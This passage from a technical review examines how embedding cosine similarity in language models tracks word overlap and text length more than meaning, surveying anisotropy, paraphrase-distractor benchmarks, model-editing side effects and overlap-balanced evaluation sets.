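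Averaging also brings unrelated texts closer together, because the deviations partly cancel while the shared vector stays. Mitra and Kumar (2026) derived the expected cosine under similar assumptions in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*. When random tokens have a cosine of 0.6, their formula gives 0.91 for two unrelated texts of seven tokens each and 0.99 for two of 46 tokens each. Real token vectors are not independent draws, but the effect also appears in practice. In the open decoder Mistral-7B, the ratio of the two texts' lengths explained 23% of the variation in cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German translations.

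Anisotropy may come from only a few of a vector's numbers. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into the contribution of each dimension:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for 97% of the average cosine between random tokens. They also largely determined which pairs looked similar. When they were removed, the remaining cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. The dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, but setting such dimensions to zero barely changed GPT-2's predictions. An edit can therefore change most of what the model uses for prediction while barely changing the cosine in that layer.

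One early explanation for anisotropy was the uneven frequency of words, but *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) also reports it in character-based language models and in models trained on images and audio. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites an analysis of the vocabulary's output vectors, not hidden states, that attributes their common shift to Adam, a standard training algorithm. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that some models do better when training keeps or increases anisotropy, and that spreading vectors evenly can conflict with forming clusters.

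Recent decoders also vary widely. In *Lost in Disambiguation*, Capone, Auriemma and colleagues (2024) measured the last-layer cosine similarity between random tokens in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: 0.14 in Mistral, 0.23 in Llama 3 and 0.75 in Gemma. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports 0.74 and 0.84 for two code decoders, even at the layer where random pairs were least similar. So not every decoder has the near-perfect similarity found in GPT-2's last layer.

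Embeddings with low anisotropy can still have cosines that match human judgments of meaning poorly. Capone and colleagues took 236 pairs of sentences that use the same ambiguous word and compared the cosine between the word's two vectors with people's ratings of how similar the two uses were. At the last layer, the correlations were −0.02 for Mistral, 0.00 for Gemma and 0.11 for Llama 3. When the models instead reasoned in text and then gave a rating, the correlations were 0.40, 0.45 and 0.62. The models could evidently use information about word senses that the cosine between these vectors did not reflect.

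### Centring and standardising

Since a shared vector inflates every cosine, one remedy is centring, which subtracts the average vector of many texts from each embedding. For example, the sentence vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the average vector of their collection is (10, 0), centring changes them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

Centring the vectors would make the cosine fall much further in the one-word test. If the tokens' deviations from the overall average are unrelated, two centred averages that share 45 of 46 tokens have a cosine of 45/46, a fall of about 0.02 instead of 0.0003. The tiny gaps under mean pooling therefore depend heavily on where the vectors lie relative to zero. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that at GPT-2's last layer, a token's average vector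 is typically only 0.3 times as far from the overall average as the overall average is from zero. In Gemma-2's deeper layers, the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7.

However, larger numbers do not necessarily mean a better ranking, and centring does not help when one dimension varies much more than the rest. Suppose three centred vectors are (5, 1), (5, −1) and (−5, 1), where the second number records meaning. The first two have a cosine of 0.92 although they differ in meaning, and the first and third have a cosine of −0.92 although they agree. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, which turns the vectors into (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both cosines are then 0, because the first dimension no longer outweighs the second.

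Timkey and van Schijndel compared these treatments on human ratings of word similarity. Standardising worked best, improving agreement with the ratings in almost every layer of every model. Centring alone usually helped, but not in GPT-2's last layer, where the dominant dimensions are far from zero and also vary a lot. After standardising, the later layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, so the measure caused much of the apparent loss of quality near the output.

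Centring can also bring only a modest gain. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which relates hidden-state cosines to language models' behavior in word-association tasks, it raised the average peak $R^2$ only from 0.665 to 0.691. Liu and Shu (2026) warn in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that centring can mislead. They cut the same Reddit comments to different lengths and embedded them with DeBERTa, a bidirectional encoder. Even after centring, the average cosine between comments varied with length: it was 0.34 at 10 words, 0.03 at 40 and 0.32 at 150. In a reanalysis of a well-known writing experiment, centring and rescaling reversed a real effect. Decoders may behave differently, but centred cosines also need to be checked against text length.

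### Synonyms, paraphrases and the choice of scale

The problem of scale affects *ALIGN-SIM*, a larger comparison in which Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested five older sentence encoders and eight large language models. For the decoders, they averaged the last layer to get embeddings. They replaced one to three verbs or adjectives with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and reported that most of the language models failed.

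That conclusion is based on an adjusted score, which multiplies each cosine by one minus the model's average cosine for random sentence pairs. The adjustment penalizes models that give high cosines to everything, but it also caps the score. BLOOM, an open decoder, had an average cosine of 0.995 for random pairs, so it could not score above 0.005 even for two identical sentences. LLaMA-3's maximum was 0.50.

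Dividing the penalty out of the published figures recovers the original cosines. For a fairer comparison, the table shows these cosines for questions from the website Quora, rescaled so that 0 is the model's average for random pairs and 1 is an identical sentence. SBERT, like SimCSE, is a BERT-based encoder trained for sentence similarity, and the other four models are decoders.

| Model | Random pairs, cosine | One synonym, cosine | One synonym, published score | One synonym, rescaled | Paraphrase, rescaled |
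|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| SimCSE | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

On the rescaled measure, three of the four decoders come close to the older encoders on synonyms. They do worse on paraphrases, which reword the whole question, while SBERT scores almost the same on both kinds of edit. This fits the idea that decoder embeddings depend more on wording, but the evidence is rough because the synonym and paraphrase tests used different samples of questions. Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues also acknowledge that some pairs labeled as paraphrases do not mean quite the same thing.

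The same penalty distorts their test of negation, which pairs a negated sentence with an affirmative paraphrase. SBERT's published score is 0.76 and LLaMA-3's is 0.44, but without the penalty, the cosines are about 0.80 and 0.88. The dataset has no random baseline, so neither set of figures shows which model did better.

Their antonym test avoids the penalty because it compares two cosines from the same model. It checks whether a sentence is closer to its paraphrase than to a version with one word replaced by its antonym, such as "more than a dozen" for "fewer than a dozen". For most sentences, the antonym version was closer in the older encoders. The decoders showed a similar pattern, and only LLaMA-2 distinguished the two somewhat. Dilution is one likely reason, since the antonym changes one word and the paraphrase changes many. Training for similarity did not solve the problem.

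The same embeddings did much better with a trained classifier. On seven classification tasks, including the sentiment of reviews and the type of a question, classifiers averaged 87.6% accuracy with LLaMA-3's embeddings and 86.9% with SBERT's. These results show that LLaMA-3's embeddings hold information about sentences that a classifier can use, but few of the tasks depend on who did what to whom.

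### Antonyms, passives and jumbled words

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, covered more kinds of edit. They drew 1,200 words from WordNet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences around them, with nine kinds of variation. For six of these kinds, the table gives the average angle in degrees between the embeddings of the original and edited sentences. A larger angle means a lower cosine.

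| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Negation | Active to passive | Paraphrase | Jumbled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 18.1 | 27.2 | 38.5 | 25.1 | 42.6 | 19.5 |
| SimCSE | 9.4 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 15.5 | 26.2 | 15.0 |
| LLaMA-2 | 12.9 | 16.8 | 22.8 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 51.9 |
| LLaMA-3 | 12.4 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 38.3 |
| Mistral | 11.2 | 14.9 | 19.7 | 24.0 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| OLMo | 13.8 | 18.7 | 24.5 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 34.7 |
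| OpenELM | 8.6 | 9.9 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 20.1 | – |

(The published jumbling results for OpenELM repeat its active-to-passive results exactly, probably through a copying error, so the table omits them.)

Angles can't be compared directly between models because their scales differ, and OpenELM's are small for every kind of edit. For every model, replacing a word with an antonym moves the embedding further than replacing it with a synonym. The antonym angle is 2.2 times the synonym angle for SimCSE and 1.5 times for SBERT, but only 1.15 to 1.4 times for the five decoders. Some of the antonym sentences are incoherent, such as one about a sunset that everyone "despised and adored", so part of the difference between antonyms and synonyms may reflect odd wording rather than opposite meaning.

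The active-to-passive column resembles the car-and-truck example, where the paraphrase puts the anchor into the passive. Changing the voice moved SBERT and SimCSE embeddings less than replacing a word with its antonym did. In all five decoders, the change of voice moved embeddings more on average, by 27 degrees in LLaMA-3 against 17 for the antonym. The comparison is loose because each kind of edit used different sentences, and some of the "passive" versions are active sentences with a different structure.

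Decoders appear to do better on tests that jumble a sentence's words. The jumbling ranged from swapping a word or two to shuffling the whole sentence. LLaMA-2's embeddings moved by 52 degrees for jumbled words and 26 for paraphrases, while SBERT's moved by 19 degrees for jumbled words and 43 for paraphrases. *ALIGN-SIM* had found the same contrast after swapping one to three pairs of words, most clearly for LLaMA-2. Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues suggest that next-token training makes decoders sensitive to word order.

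But a decoder could react to jumbled word order without representing how the meaning changed. Most jumbled sentences are ungrammatical, like the random edits of Qureshi and colleagues, and a decoder has learned which words can plausibly follow which. The distractor "A blue car hit the red truck" is as grammatical as the anchor, so a reaction to broken grammar would not help a model tell them apart.

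## Tests that set a paraphrase against a look-alike sentence

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues tested several recent models on grammatical distractors like the one about the car and the truck. They collected triplets from two datasets. At every layer of each model, they measured whether the anchor was closer to its paraphrase or to the distractor.

### The success rate

Each triplet contains an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ and a distractor $d$. If $\delta_\ell$ is the distance between two embeddings at layer $\ell$, the success rate over $N$ triplets is

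$$\text{SR}_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(a,p,d)} \mathbb{1}\left[\, \delta_\ell(a,p) < \min\{\delta_\ell(a,d),\ \delta_\ell(p,d)\} \,\right]$$

The term in brackets counts as 1 when the anchor and the paraphrase are the closest of the three pairs, and as 0 otherwise.

If the three distances were interchangeable, each pair would be closest a third of the time, so chance would be one third. In real embeddings, however, the paraphrase and the distractor will usually be the farthest apart, because they differ in both wording and meaning. If they always were, only the two distances from the anchor would matter, and guessing would succeed half the time. An embedding that reflected only shared words would do far worse than either figure on triplets like the one about the car and the truck, where the distractor has all of the anchor's words. A success rate well below one third is therefore a sign that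 the embedding systematically favors shared wording.

### CounterFact and SugarCrepe++

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built CounterFact to check whether editing a fact in a model changes what the model knows or only its choice of words. The entries are unfinished statements for a model to complete. Each record has a main prompt, two paraphrases of it, and ten "neighborhood" prompts that call for the same kind of fact about a different subject. One triplet is:

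- Anchor: "Justin Fleming was originally from"
- Paraphrase: "Justin Fleming was native to"
- Distractor: "Andrew Durante is originally from"

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues used 5,000 records from a version of the dataset with extra paraphrases written by a language model. For each record, they kept the five neighborhood prompts closest in wording to the main prompt, which gave 25 triplets per record and 125,000 in total.

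In CounterFact, shared words do not always favor the distractor, because the paraphrase keeps the subject's name. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) measured an average Jaccard overlap with the main prompt of 0.40 for paraphrases and 0.43 for neighborhood prompts. If every word had a fixed vector at right angles to all the others, mean pooling would give the Fleming anchor a cosine of 0.60 with its paraphrase and 0.40 with the distractor, so a program that only counts words would pass this triplet. The same program would fail when the anchor is "Thomas Arne died in the city of", the paraphrase is "Thomas Arne lost their life at", and the distractor is "Bill Brandt died in the city of", because the cosines are 0.31 for the paraphrase and 0.71 for the distractor.

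SugarCrepe++ is harder for a method that only counts shared words. In *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) took photo captions from MS-COCO and the distractors that an earlier dataset had paired with them. They had Mistral 7B write and check a paraphrase of each caption, and two experts then corrected the results. The dataset has 4,757 triplets and was designed for models that match images to text, but it also works with the text alone. For the caption "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake", the distractor is "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake" and the paraphrase is "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon". The distractor's Jaccard overlap with the caption is 1.0, and the paraphrase's is 0.55.

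### Results by layer and pooling rule

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two open decoder families, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They plotted the success rate at each layer for mean pooling and for last-token pooling.

Mean pooling generally did better than last-token pooling. It was clearly and consistently better on CounterFact, but the gap was usually smaller on SugarCrepe++, where the two were often comparable. The researchers' explanation is that a single token's state doesn't contain enough information about the sentence to represent its meaning.

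Another possible explanation is that part of mean pooling's advantage on CounterFact comes from matching names, which is a match of wording. Mean pooling includes the states at the name, which the anchor shares with the paraphrase but not with the distractor. Last-token pooling uses only the state at the final token. In the Fleming example, the anchor and distractor both end in *from*, while the paraphrase ends in *to*. The anchor and distractor can also have the same next word. Arne and Brandt both died in London, so next-token training favors similar states at the end of both prompts. SugarCrepe++ captions rarely contain a name to match, and mean pooling's advantage is smaller there, as this explanation would predict.

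With mean pooling, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers, then recovered and leveled off in the upper layers. With last-token pooling, it stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably. A probe also had the most trouble identifying the input token in the middle layers, so the dip does not simply reflect the model representing words especially clearly there. Researchers disagree about how good middle layers are in general, based largely on evidence from probes.

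Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues had found a similar pattern in older models, using 500 CounterFact triplets. They compared only the two distances from the anchor, so guessing would put the distractor closer half the time. After the first layer, the distractor was seldom closer in the early layers, more often closer in the middle layers, and then slightly less often toward the end. At layer 2, the distractor was closer in 11% of triplets for LLaMA-2 7B and 10% for GPT2-XL. A model can compute little of a sentence's meaning in two layers, so these low failure rates are a further hint that success on CounterFact depends largely on matching names.

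The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions had nearly the same success rates up to about the middle of the network, after which the rates of the instruction-tuned versions rose faster. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues conclude that the influence of wording arises mainly in pretraining, because relying on surface cues can be an efficient way to predict the next token. The similar rates in the early layers show that instruction tuning leaves the influence largely in place there. But averaging fixed word vectors favors the distractor even without any layers, so pretraining may have reduced an influence that was there from the start. Comparing the model with an untrained copy of itself would help separate the two possibilities.

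Changing the prompt around the text had little effect on these curves. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B on CounterFact, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues compared a bare prompt with three prefixes, including "query:" and an instruction to represent the text for retrieval. The distance correlation between the resulting curves (maximum 1) averaged 0.993 for mean pooling and 0.78 for last-token pooling. The last token's state varied more in the second half of the network, closer to where the model makes its prediction.

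### Models trained for similarity

Two models with contrastive training, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, were nearly perfect on CounterFact, which is unsurprising because the subject's name is usually enough to separate the paraphrase from the distractor. They did much worse on SugarCrepe++. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues report that the models performed best when the main object changed and struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed. KaLM is built on Gemma 3 but lets every token attend to every other, so causal attention cannot fully explain these failures.

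Dumpala and colleagues report results for two earlier decoder-based embedding models, E5-Mistral-7B and AnglE-LLaMA-7B. As with the success rate, they count a success when the two correct captions have a higher cosine with each other than either has with the distractor. The table gives the percentage of successes for each kind of change, alongside the human scores.

| Change | Example | E5-Mistral | AnglE-LLaMA | People |
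|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace object | clocks on the *wall* → on the *ceiling* | 96.7 | 95.2 | 97.0 |
| Replace attribute | *open* pizza boxes → *closed* | 87.1 | 84.4 | 98.3 |
| Replace relation | parked *inside* a building → *outside* | 80.5 | 81.4 | 96.7 |
| Swap attribute | *two* devices on the laptop → devices on *two* laptops | 37.8 | 45.8 | 93.3 |
| Swap object | holds a *spoon*, looks at a *cupcake* → the reverse | 33.5 | 38.0 | 96.7 |

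Performance here depends more on whether the distractor introduces a new word than on whether the change concerns an object, an attribute or a relation. E5-Mistral succeeded on 87.1% of triplets when a new attribute replaced the old one, but on only 37.8% when existing attributes were swapped. A swap leaves the words almost unchanged, so the embedding has to reflect how they fit together to tell the sentences apart. The car-and-truck distractor is also an attribute swap, and these figures suggest that even a decoder trained for similarity would often get it wrong.

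Several smaller encoders scored well below one third on swaps. BGE-small, for example, succeeded on 15.5% of object swaps, which suggests that it consistently preferred the distractor. Scores near one third therefore do not mean that the models were guessing. The best model on swaps was Sentence-T5-xl, an embedding model built from the encoder-decoder T5, with 47.4% on objects and 49.3% on attributes. Size helped less than one might expect on some changes. When a relation was replaced, BGE-small scored only five points lower than E5-Mistral, which has more than 200 times as many parameters.

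An overall average can hide the weakness on swaps, which make up only 911 of the 4,757 triplets. E5-Mistral's accuracy works out to about 79% over the whole dataset, but 67% if the five kinds of change count equally.

For the human scores, four graduate students each picked the odd caption out in 150 triplets. They averaged 96%, so the right answer is usually clear to readers. But they could compare the captions word by word, whereas a sentence embedding is computed without reference to the other captions. Dumpala and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, the photo and all three captions at once. When the prompt required it to choose one caption as wrong, it got 67.6% of object swaps and 85.8% of attribute swaps right. GPT-4o is a different model and also had the photo, so its scores are only loosely comparable with those of the embeddings. The scores are consistent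 with the possibility that comparing captions directly is easier than comparing their embeddings.

### An uneven contest

When a model fails a triplet, wording affected the distance between two vectors more than meaning did. The vectors may still encode the meaning, as in the three-number example at the start.

Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues tested whether training could bring such a hidden difference out. They froze the language model and trained a small two-layer network $g$ on its layer-2 vectors, using 1,000 CounterFact tuples. For an anchor $a$ with a paraphrase $p$ or a distractor $d$, the losses were

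$$L_p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|g(a) - g(p)\|^2, \qquad L_d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\max(0,\ m - \|g(a) - g(d)\|)\big]^2$$

Lowering $L_p$ pulls paraphrases toward the anchor, while lowering $L_d$ pushes distractors away until they are at least a margin $m$ from it. On 500 other tuples, the share in which the distractor was closer to the anchor than the paraphrase was fell from 11% to 0% for LLaMA-2 7B and from 10% to 2.8% for GPT2-XL. The original vectors therefore contained enough information to tell nearly all the paraphrases from the distractors, although the distances between those vectors did not always reflect it. Since the network could succeed by giving more weight to names, the result is weak evidence about whether the vectors also record who did what to whom. A similar experiment on the swaps in SugarCrepe++ would be a stronger test.

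Mean pooling also favors the distractor, because averaging dilutes the effect of each changed word and the distractor usually changes fewer words than the paraphrase. A failure can therefore reflect the averaging as well as weak encoding of meaning.

The distractor usually shares the anchor's topic as well as its words. "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" and the same sentence with *outside* describe similar scenes, and someone searching for photos of parked motorcycles might want both. An embedding that tracked topic but ignored exact wording could therefore place them close together, so we can't use these triplets to distinguish it from an embedding that tracks words. A higher score on replacements than on swaps doesn't settle the question either, because replacing an object also changes the scene more. To separate word overlap from other kinds of similarity, a test has to hold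 the overlap constant.

SugarCrepe++ also contains only short descriptions of visible scenes, so results on it may not carry over to arguments, instructions or news reports. Some of the paraphrases are stilted, such as "The laptop is positioned below the two electronic devices", and a model could place such a sentence further from the original because of its style. Others lose a detail: in one published triplet, the original caption describes a black and white photograph and the paraphrase mentions only a photograph. The high human scores suggest that such flaws do not explain the models' poor results on swaps, though they may lower those results a little.

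### Editing a model's facts

The influence of wording can cause problems when developers edit a fact in a model, such as Justin Fleming's birthplace. The edit should also change the model's answers to paraphrases of the prompt, but not its answers about Andrew Durante.

GRACE edits a model's behavior without changing its weights. It stores a vector for the edited prompt and applies the edit whenever a new prompt's vector is close enough. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues tested it with LLaMA-2 7B on 2,000 CounterFact edits. GRACE left 99.7% of neighborhood prompts unaffected but applied the edit to only 0.2% of paraphrases. They attribute this to a very strict distance threshold, which excludes nearly every paraphrase along with the neighborhood prompts. Their own method instead measures the distance between vectors after passing them through the trained network $g$. It left 86.9% of neighborhood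 prompts unaffected and applied the edit to 90.6% of paraphrases.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues looked for the same problem in a method that changes the weights. AlphaEdit starts from a proposed update $\Delta$ to one of the model's weight matrices. It collects the internal vectors of inputs on which the model's behavior should stay the same, arranges them as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, and removes the part of the update that would affect them, so that $\Delta K_0 = 0$. The method doesn't guarantee this for inputs outside that collection.

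Researchers made 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B and compared its next-token predictions before and after, using prompts about subjects the edits did not concern. One set of prompts kept the wording of the edited prompt but replaced the subject's name with another. For the other set, a language model rewrote the prompts to share as few words as possible with the edited one.

| Change after editing | Similar wording | Different wording |
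|---|---|---|
| Most likely next token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Share of probability moved, top 20 tokens | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, top 20 tokens | 0.290 | 0.242 |
| An edited answer appears in the top 20 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| An edited answer appears in the top 50 | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| An edited answer appears in the top 100 | 14.2% | 7.2% |

(The Jensen–Shannon divergence is another measure of the difference between two probability distributions.)

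Prompts worded like the edited one changed more on every measure in the table. But the top prediction changed for 49.3% of the prompts with different wording, and similar wording raised that share by only about seven percentage points, so most of the disturbance occurred without close similarity to the edited prompt. The new answers also spread to look-alike prompts mainly as less likely candidates, since the two sets of prompts barely differed in the top 20 tokens.

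The two sets may differ in more than word overlap. The rewriting instructions banned question words and required each prompt to stop just before the answer, which may have produced less natural prompts. If Llama's original predictions differed in certainty between the two sets, the same edit could change the top token more often in one set than in the other. The experiment tests a decoder-only model, but it measures predictions, which depend on token-level states throughout the network, rather than distances between pooled sentence vectors.

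### Scoring summaries

In another test, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues took 500 documents from a summarization dataset and had a language model write a distractor for each, reusing as much of the document's vocabulary as possible without conveying any of its content. They then compared the distractor's score with that of the human-written reference summary.

BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality, matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the cosines. It scored the distractor at least as high as the reference summary for 64% of documents, with a mean of 0.691 for distractors and 0.649 for references. BARTScore, which uses the probability a model assigns to the summary's words, made the same error for 20% of documents. The dataset's reference summaries are extremely condensed, so distractors written to reuse the source's words have a large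 advantage in any token-by-token match.

Neither figure is evidence about decoder-only models. The BERTScore test used DeBERTa, a bidirectional encoder, and the BARTScore test used BART, which has a bidirectional encoder and a separate decoder. BERTScore also compares individual token vectors instead of pooled ones, so its failures show that shared wording can inflate a similarity score even when token vectors are not averaged.

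## Tests that hold word overlap constant

In SugarCrepe++ triplets, the distractor usually shares more words with the anchor than the paraphrase does. Many test sets have this imbalance because a writer can reverse an instruction by changing one word, as in "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug", but usually replaces most of the words to restate it. Word overlap is therefore a confounder, and an embedding that responds to both meaning and overlap can still rank the distractor above the paraphrase.

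*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured word overlap in short instructions about software and clinical work. Reversals had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original instruction, while full restatements had about 0.06.

### Varying meaning and overlap separately

The remedy is to vary meaning and overlap independently. For the anchor "A red car hit the blue truck", four sentences would do it:

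| | Overlap 0.78 | Overlap 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Same event | The blue truck was hit by a red car | A crimson automobile struck the azure lorry |
| Roles reversed | A red car was hit by the blue truck | The azure lorry struck a crimson automobile |

The two sentences in each column contain exactly the same words, so counting shared words cannot distinguish them. They are also the same length, which removes most of the advantage that averaging gives to small edits.

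Frias built a corpus of this kind for two tasks: deciding whether two hypotheses are the same and whether a rewritten constraint still holds. Each task has ten anchors with one variant in each of the four cells, for a total of 80 pairs. A first version, written by hand, failed the overlap check because overlap still differed between the two meaning classes (0.72 against 0.52). For the final version, Frias generated the sentences and matched their overlap for each anchor before running any embedding model.

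The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine than a random pair with opposite meanings. If $S$ and $O$ are the two sets of pairs, then, ignoring ties,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|S|\,|O|} \sum_{s \in S} \sum_{o \in O} \mathbb{1}\left[\cos(s) > \cos(o)\right]$$

Random guessing scores 0.5, and a score of 0 means every opposite pair had a higher cosine than every matching pair. Frias tested nine configurations of seven embedding models on both tasks, which gives 18 results for each comparison.

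| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| High-overlap reversals against low-overlap restatements | 0.000 in 13 of 18 results, at most 0.040 in the rest |
| Same against opposite meaning, within each overlap level | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Reversal against paraphrase at about 0.72 overlap, best two configurations | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| High against low overlap, within each meaning class | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The comparison in the top row imitates a naturally written test set. A program that only counted shared words would also score about zero there, so we can't tell from the models' zeros whether their embeddings encode meaning. When word overlap was balanced, the same models' scores ranged from chance to fairly good.

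Word overlap also misled Frias. In all 180 cases of an early comparison, reversing a sentence moved its embedding less than restating the sentence did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. With overlap matched, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

The bottom row confirms that wording strongly affects the cosine, although its near-perfect scores depend on the wide gap between high and low overlap. When Frias compared pairs whose overlap differed by only 0.08 to 0.16, the AUROC for wording fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

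The range of 0.79 to 0.90 is probably somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best two of nine configurations, on very small samples. The 95% interval for the top score, 0.90, runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Eight of the 18 results for this comparison were reliably above chance.

### A deployed check and three repairs

The best cosine threshold depends on word overlap, so applying one fixed threshold to every pair can be unreliable even when the embeddings rank pairs well at matched overlap. In Frias's corpus, the best threshold differed between the two overlap levels by a median of 0.26.

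Frias tested such a threshold in a working agent system, where a drift check compares an instruction with its rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning, which scored between 0.832 and 0.9997. The drug example scored 0.96. A stricter threshold would have helped little, because 15 faithful rewrites scored in an overlapping range, from 0.869 to 0.993. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, the mean of the accuracies on faithful and altered versions was only 0.57 on one set of sentences and 0.55 on the other.

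Weakening *must* to *should* and changing a quantity were both harder cases than negation. Negation had an AUROC of 0.43 on the first set and 0.44 on the second, compared with 0.00 and 0.125 for the weakened wording and 0.16 and 0.07 for the changed quantity. These sets were not balanced for word overlap, so the low figures may again partly reflect how few words each change replaced.

Frias then tried three repairs:

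- Switching to mxbai, one of the two best models in the balanced test, gave 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second.
- A rule that took both cosine and word overlap into account scored 0.750 on the first set but 0.533 on the second.
- A classifier that reads both sentences together and judges whether one follows from the other had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second.

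The second set came from a separate writing session and had a different relation between wording and meaning. In the first set, faithful rewrites had word overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 with their originals, while altered versions averaged about 0.65. In the second, the overlap for faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. A correction for overlap that works on one writer's sentences can therefore fail on another's.

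These results come from very small corpora. One annotator labeled the balanced corpus, and one language model generated the sentences under one operator. The separate writing session also used a language model, without access to the earlier material, rather than an independent person.

Frias names five model families (nomic, bge, mxbai, e5 and gte) without giving their architectures, so it is also unclear whether any of the seven models is a decoder. *Beyond Massive Text Embedding Benchmarks (MTEB)*, a comparison of embedding models, lists bge-base and e5-base-v2 as BERT-based, but the e5 family also includes the decoder-based E5-Mistral. Most of the seven are probably BERT-type encoders, so their AUROCs are not evidence about decoder-only models. However, the confounder comes from the test sentences, so it can distort any model's results, including those Rizwan and colleagues report on look-alike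 triplets.

### Earlier tests on phrases and word swaps

Yu and Ettinger (2020) had already controlled for overlap in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*. From 3,345 pairs of two-word phrases that people had rated for similarity, they selected the 410 pairs in which both phrases contain the same words in opposite orders. People rated the similarity of "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.81, but that of "law school" and "school law" at only 0.38.

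On the full dataset, cosine similarities correlated well with the ratings. On the 410 reversed pairs, the correlation often fell to about zero, and it stayed below 0.3 even when the phrases appeared inside sentences. Some of this drop could come from how the pairs were selected, because correlations tend to be lower when ratings vary less.

Yu and Ettinger also trained a small neural network classifier to recognize paraphrases when every pair shared exactly half its words. For example, "communication infrastructure" matches "telecommunications infrastructure" but not "data infrastructure". Accuracy was slightly above 50%, and about 60% at best with sentence context. Good vectors for single words should have helped in this example, since *telecommunications* is closer in meaning to *communication* than *data* is. The low accuracy may therefore be due as much to the classifier as to how the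 models combine words. The models tested were BERT, three related models and XLNet, none of which is GPT-style.

PAWS applies the same control to whole sentences by swapping words or phrases. Both its paraphrases and its non-paraphrases have high word overlap. In one paraphrase pair, "Stuttgart, Berlin (Germany)" becomes "Germany (Stuttgart, Berlin)". In a non-paraphrase pair, "public profile debates" and "specific discussions" become "public discussions" and "profile specific discussions".

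In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021), Yu and Ettinger trained the five models on 11,988 PAWS pairs. The models classified 80% to 91% of the test pairs correctly, but their correlations on the reversed phrases mostly stayed low or fell. One likely reason is a shortcut in PAWS. A linear classifier given only the relative distance between the swapped words got 71% right, so a model could learn much of the task without learning how word order changes meaning.

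### STS3k and the averaged-word baseline

Overlap counts only identical words, but an average of good word vectors also reflects similarity between synonyms. In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025) used such an average as a baseline and found that it did surprisingly well on standard similarity benchmarks, so they created STS3k, a dataset of 2,800 sentence pairs with about 20 human ratings per pair.

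Of these, 1,735 pairs form an adversarial part. Some have similar meanings but share fewer words, often because one sentence has extra details. For example, "The plane crashed in the desert" is paired with a sentence about a cargo plane crashing at night in a rocky desert near an oasis. Others share most of their words but differ in meaning, such as "The professor asked the student for help" and the same sentence with the professor and the student swapped.

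The table shows rank correlations with human ratings. DefSent and SentBERT are BERT-type sentence encoders. VerbNet-CN identifies who acts, what happens and who or what is affected, then compares the word vectors for each role separately instead of using one vector per sentence.

| Method | Standard benchmark (STSb) | STS3k, ordinary pairs | STS3k, adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.69 | 0.80 | −0.29 |
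| SentBERT | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| DefSent | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| VerbNet-CN | – | 0.65 | 0.65 |

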